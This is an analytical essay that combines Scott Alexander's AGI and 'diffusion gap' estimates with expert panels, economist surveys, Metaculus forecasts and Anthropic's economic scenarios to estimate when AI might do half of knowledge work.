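A forecast for the whole economy requires more than executives' plans for their own firms. It needs estimates of when AI will be able to do most knowledge work and how long employers will then take to give it that work. Scott Alexander published both estimates in June 2026, and they are simple enough to multiply.

### Alexander's two estimates

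At Astral Codex Ten, Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of existing by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He uses "diffusion gap" to mean the time between AGI's arrival and AI actually doing half of knowledge-work jobs. It includes the time needed to release the AI, satisfy regulators and train it for particular uses. He gives the gap a 25% chance of being shorter than three years and a 50% chance of being shorter than ten.

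He doesn't specify whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of the year, but the end is more likely because the start was only six months away when he wrote. He says in a footnote that he hasn't changed his mind since *AI 2027*, because his own dates were always somewhat later than those of the group that wrote it. All of his dates assume no catastrophe such as nuclear war and no international pause on AI research. He thinks there is a 40% chance that the US and China will agree to a pause before AI becomes too powerful to stop, so his dates would be later if they allowed for one.

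If the two estimates are independent, there is about a 6% chance (0.25 × 0.25) that AGI arrives by the end of 2027 and the gap is shorter than three years. AI would then be doing half of knowledge work by the end of 2030. This could also happen by 2030 in other ways, such as AGI in 2028 followed by a two-year gap. If we spread Alexander's probabilities evenly between the dates he gives, the total chance of AI doing half of knowledge work by the end of 2030 is about 8%.

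Automation of most work by the end of 2027 is much less likely. Even if AGI arrived today, the gap would have to close in about 13 months. If the 25% chance of a gap of three years or less is spread evenly over those years, the chance of a gap that short is 9%. Multiplying that by the 25% chance of AGI gives about 2%. AGI would probably arrive partway through the period and leave less time, which lowers the figure to about 1%. Even that may be too high, because a gap of a few months seems less likely than one of two or three years.

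Alexander's single most likely scenario has AGI arriving in 2031 and more than half of jobs automated by the late 2030s. Adding his two medians would give 2044. These dates are compatible because he gives substantial probability to very late dates, which makes the medians later without changing the most likely year. He mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on ability, but prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's.

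A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that anyone who gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 should accept a bet at three to one that employment in knowledge work will be collapsing by the end of that year. Others pointed out that this ignores the delay between AGI arriving and employers adopting it. Two more comments show how hard it is to describe that delay with one number. A technical lead at a software company wrote that his job had become almost unrecognisable in 18 months. Someone at a state agency replied that nothing had changed there in that time, and that the IT department couldn't keep the existing software up to date.

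### Why the two estimates may not be independent

Multiplying the estimates is valid only if the length of the gap is independent of whether AGI arrives by 2027. The two are probably related, but it isn't obvious whether arrival by 2027 would make a longer or a shorter gap more likely.

AGI that early would most likely mean that AI had sped up its own development, and the speed-up might well continue. Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields will follow within a year of AGI, and a 50% chance within four years. In most of the futures he considers, this smarter AI arrives before ordinary AGI has finished spreading. It might be better than any consultant at planning its own adoption. If early arrival raised the chance of a gap under three years from 25% to 50%, the combined chance would rise from 6% to 12.5%.

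On the other hand, AGI in 2027 would reach companies that had done little to prepare. By 2034, the pump manufacturer might have an agent with a long record of small payments, suppliers who send invoices in a standard format, and court rulings on who pays for errors, but in 2027 it would have little of this. A sudden advance could also alarm governments or lead developers to keep the model to themselves. Alexander counts the wait for a release as part of the gap. If early arrival cut the chance of a short gap to 10%, the combined chance would be 2.5%.

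Over three years, these effects could roughly cancel out. Over one year, the lack of preparation seems more important, because contracts and security reviews can take months however capable the product is. The combined chance can't exceed the 25% chance that AGI arrives by 2027, even if its arrival guaranteed a short gap.

### Later dates from a panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026 when AGI would arrive under its stricter definition. That definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a limited cost. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with an unusually accurate forecasting record.

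Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Under that assumption, experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, so the unconditional chance is about 20% (0.8 × 0.25). By the same reasoning, the unconditional chance wouldn't pass 50% until the late 2050s. These estimates are approximate because they combine median answers to separate questions.

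Alexander's 50% by 2034 is far more optimistic than the panel's forecast, but some of the difference comes from the definitions. An AI that could replace most office workers but not the best tax lawyers might meet his definition of AGI but not the panel's. His definition also has no limit on cost and doesn't depend on a vote. The definitions probably don't explain all of the difference, though. Both dates are for ability alone.

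Some evidence suggests that the panel underestimates how quickly AI's abilities will improve. Experts in the same survey forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, on METR's measure. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, AI had already made most of the progress that experts expected by December.

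Other forecasters have been moving their AGI dates earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), which tracks individual forecasts, finds that everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 made it earlier. In 2025, only one of the forecasters it tracks moved theirs earlier. The change is a reason to take the new dates seriously, but forecasters can all shift in the same direction and later reverse.

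### Forecasts of use

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also predicted, before November 2025, that generative AI would assist with 8% of US work hours in 2027 and 18% in 2030. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, quotes these forecasts. In December 2025, the market gave a 38% chance that the 2027 share would be between 5% and 10%, and at most a 3% chance that it would be above half. Only 15 people had traded on the question, so the market is weak evidence.

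These forecasts count the hours people work with AI's help, so they aren't forecasts of automation, and they exclude work that agents do unattended.

Economists expect a long delay even if AI improves very quickly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, among others, between October 2025 and February 2026. In one scenario, by 2030 AI outperforms all software engineers and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, while robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. The economists thought there was a 14% chance that 2030 would look most like this. Their median forecast for that scenario was that labour force participation would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030.

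Most people who have or want jobs today would still be in the labour force in a world where machines could do nearly all of their work. This is plausible for 2030, because the machines might be only a few months old by then. The same scenario's forecast of 55% labour force participation in 2050 is harder to accept, because companies would have had 20 years to adopt the machines. The economists were very unsure about that forecast, with an 80% range from 45.5% to 61%. To explain their forecasts, some cited the long delays with earlier technologies, and others cited the years needed to build power plants and data centres.

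The most current forecasts are in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which updates with each new prediction. In early December 2026, the median forecast was for US employment to be 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035. Official projections that don't assume a large effect from AI have employment growing by about 3% over the decade, so the forecast for 2035 is about seven percentage points lower. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports an expected loss of 17.2% by 2035 in the occupations that forecasters consider most vulnerable.

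One forecaster compared AI with digital photography. Employment among people who processed photographs took five years to fall by half, from 2010 to 2015, even though the technology they worked with was more or less obsolete. The forecaster expects new companies built around AI to need several years to displace existing ones. Another thought that heavy users of AI might speed up automation by putting competitive pressure on everybody else.

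Metaculus participants compete for prizes and places in accuracy rankings but stake no money, so it isn't a prediction market. It has a good record, but mostly on questions that resolve sooner than these. Employment figures also don't reflect automation at companies that keep their staff and produce more, but it is hard to imagine AI doing most of the country's work by the end of 2027 while employment follows its usual trend.

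### Anthropic's scenarios

Anthropic's economists Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) combine ability and use in a single model. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* describes three possible paths for the US economy up to the start of 2030. The economists multiply the share of tasks AI can affect, weighted by economic value, by the share of cases in which people use it for those tasks. They then assume that AI does some of this work alone and the rest with a person.

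| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those cases in which people use it | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All tasks done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| All tasks AI does alone | about 1% | 2% | 9% | 27% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios, so the middle one can't be read as Anthropic's forecast. The extreme scenario still helps test the 2027 claim. In it, the economy grows 15% a year by 2030 and nearly one in five knowledge workers is unemployed, yet AI is involved in less than a third of all work. The scenarios also differ very little before 2028. Under the paper's growth formula, AI would be involved in about 2%, 4% or 7.5% of all tasks at the end of 2027, depending on the scenario.

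The starting figure for ability is probably too low, because it comes from Massenkoff and McCrory, who measured what people use Claude for rather than what AI could do. We can avoid this problem by assuming that AI will be able to do all cognitive work by the end of 2027. In the model, cognitive work is the work of managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, who make up 62.4% of US workers. In the extreme scenario, people would by then be using AI in about 25% of the cases where it could help, so it would be involved in about 16% of all work. To reach half of all work, they would have to use it in 80% of those cases. But an AI that capable might spread faster than the formula predicts, and the same uncertainty makes Alexander's two estimates hard to multiply.

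Alexander's milestone is far short of most of society's work, because by the same figures, half of the jobs in these occupations would be about 31% of all US jobs.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports what outside economists thought of the model. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. The model also leaves out rapid advances in robotics. Peter McCrory, one of the model's creators, told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the scenarios "are not predetermined" and that people have some control over which one happens.

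Ordinary Americans seem to expect a large diffusion gap too. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. The median respondent expected AI to do six of them as well as a skilled professional by 2030, but thought people would use it for only 40% of the work it could do. They expected AI to do about half of that 40% on its own.

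### What the results of autumn 2026 change

All of these estimates except the live Metaculus forecasts predate the mathematical results of November 2026. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in ten days that month, AI helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis and proofs separating major classes of algebraic problems by their difficulty. A year earlier, the experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) had given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem such as the Riemann hypothesis by 2040. A success 14 years before the deadline is another sign that experts' dates for ability are too late, though it doesn't prove that 60% was wrong.

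Forecasts of how much AI is used may not need to change as much as forecasts of its ability. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) predicted that by the end of 2027 language models would have reached a plateau and produced no important scientific breakthroughs except by accident, and that AI wouldn't have taken many jobs outside a few fields. The prediction about breakthroughs failed with more than a year to go, but the one about jobs could easily come true.

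If the autumn results justified doubling Alexander's estimate of the chance of AGI by the end of 2027, from 25% to 50%, the chance that AGI arrives by then and the gap lasts less than three years would rise to 12.5%. The chance that AI is doing half of knowledge work by the end of 2027 would rise to about 2%.

One of Alexander's readers thought in June that Anthropic's Fable already met the definition of AGI, although another complained that it still got stuck in loops and wrote nonsense. If a model that meets the definition exists today, the forecast depends only on the gap between having that model and AI doing half of knowledge work. If Alexander's estimate is spread evenly over the three years, there is still only about a 9% chance that the gap closes by the end of 2027. Anyone who thinks that outcome is likely has to believe that companies will adopt AI several times faster than he expects.
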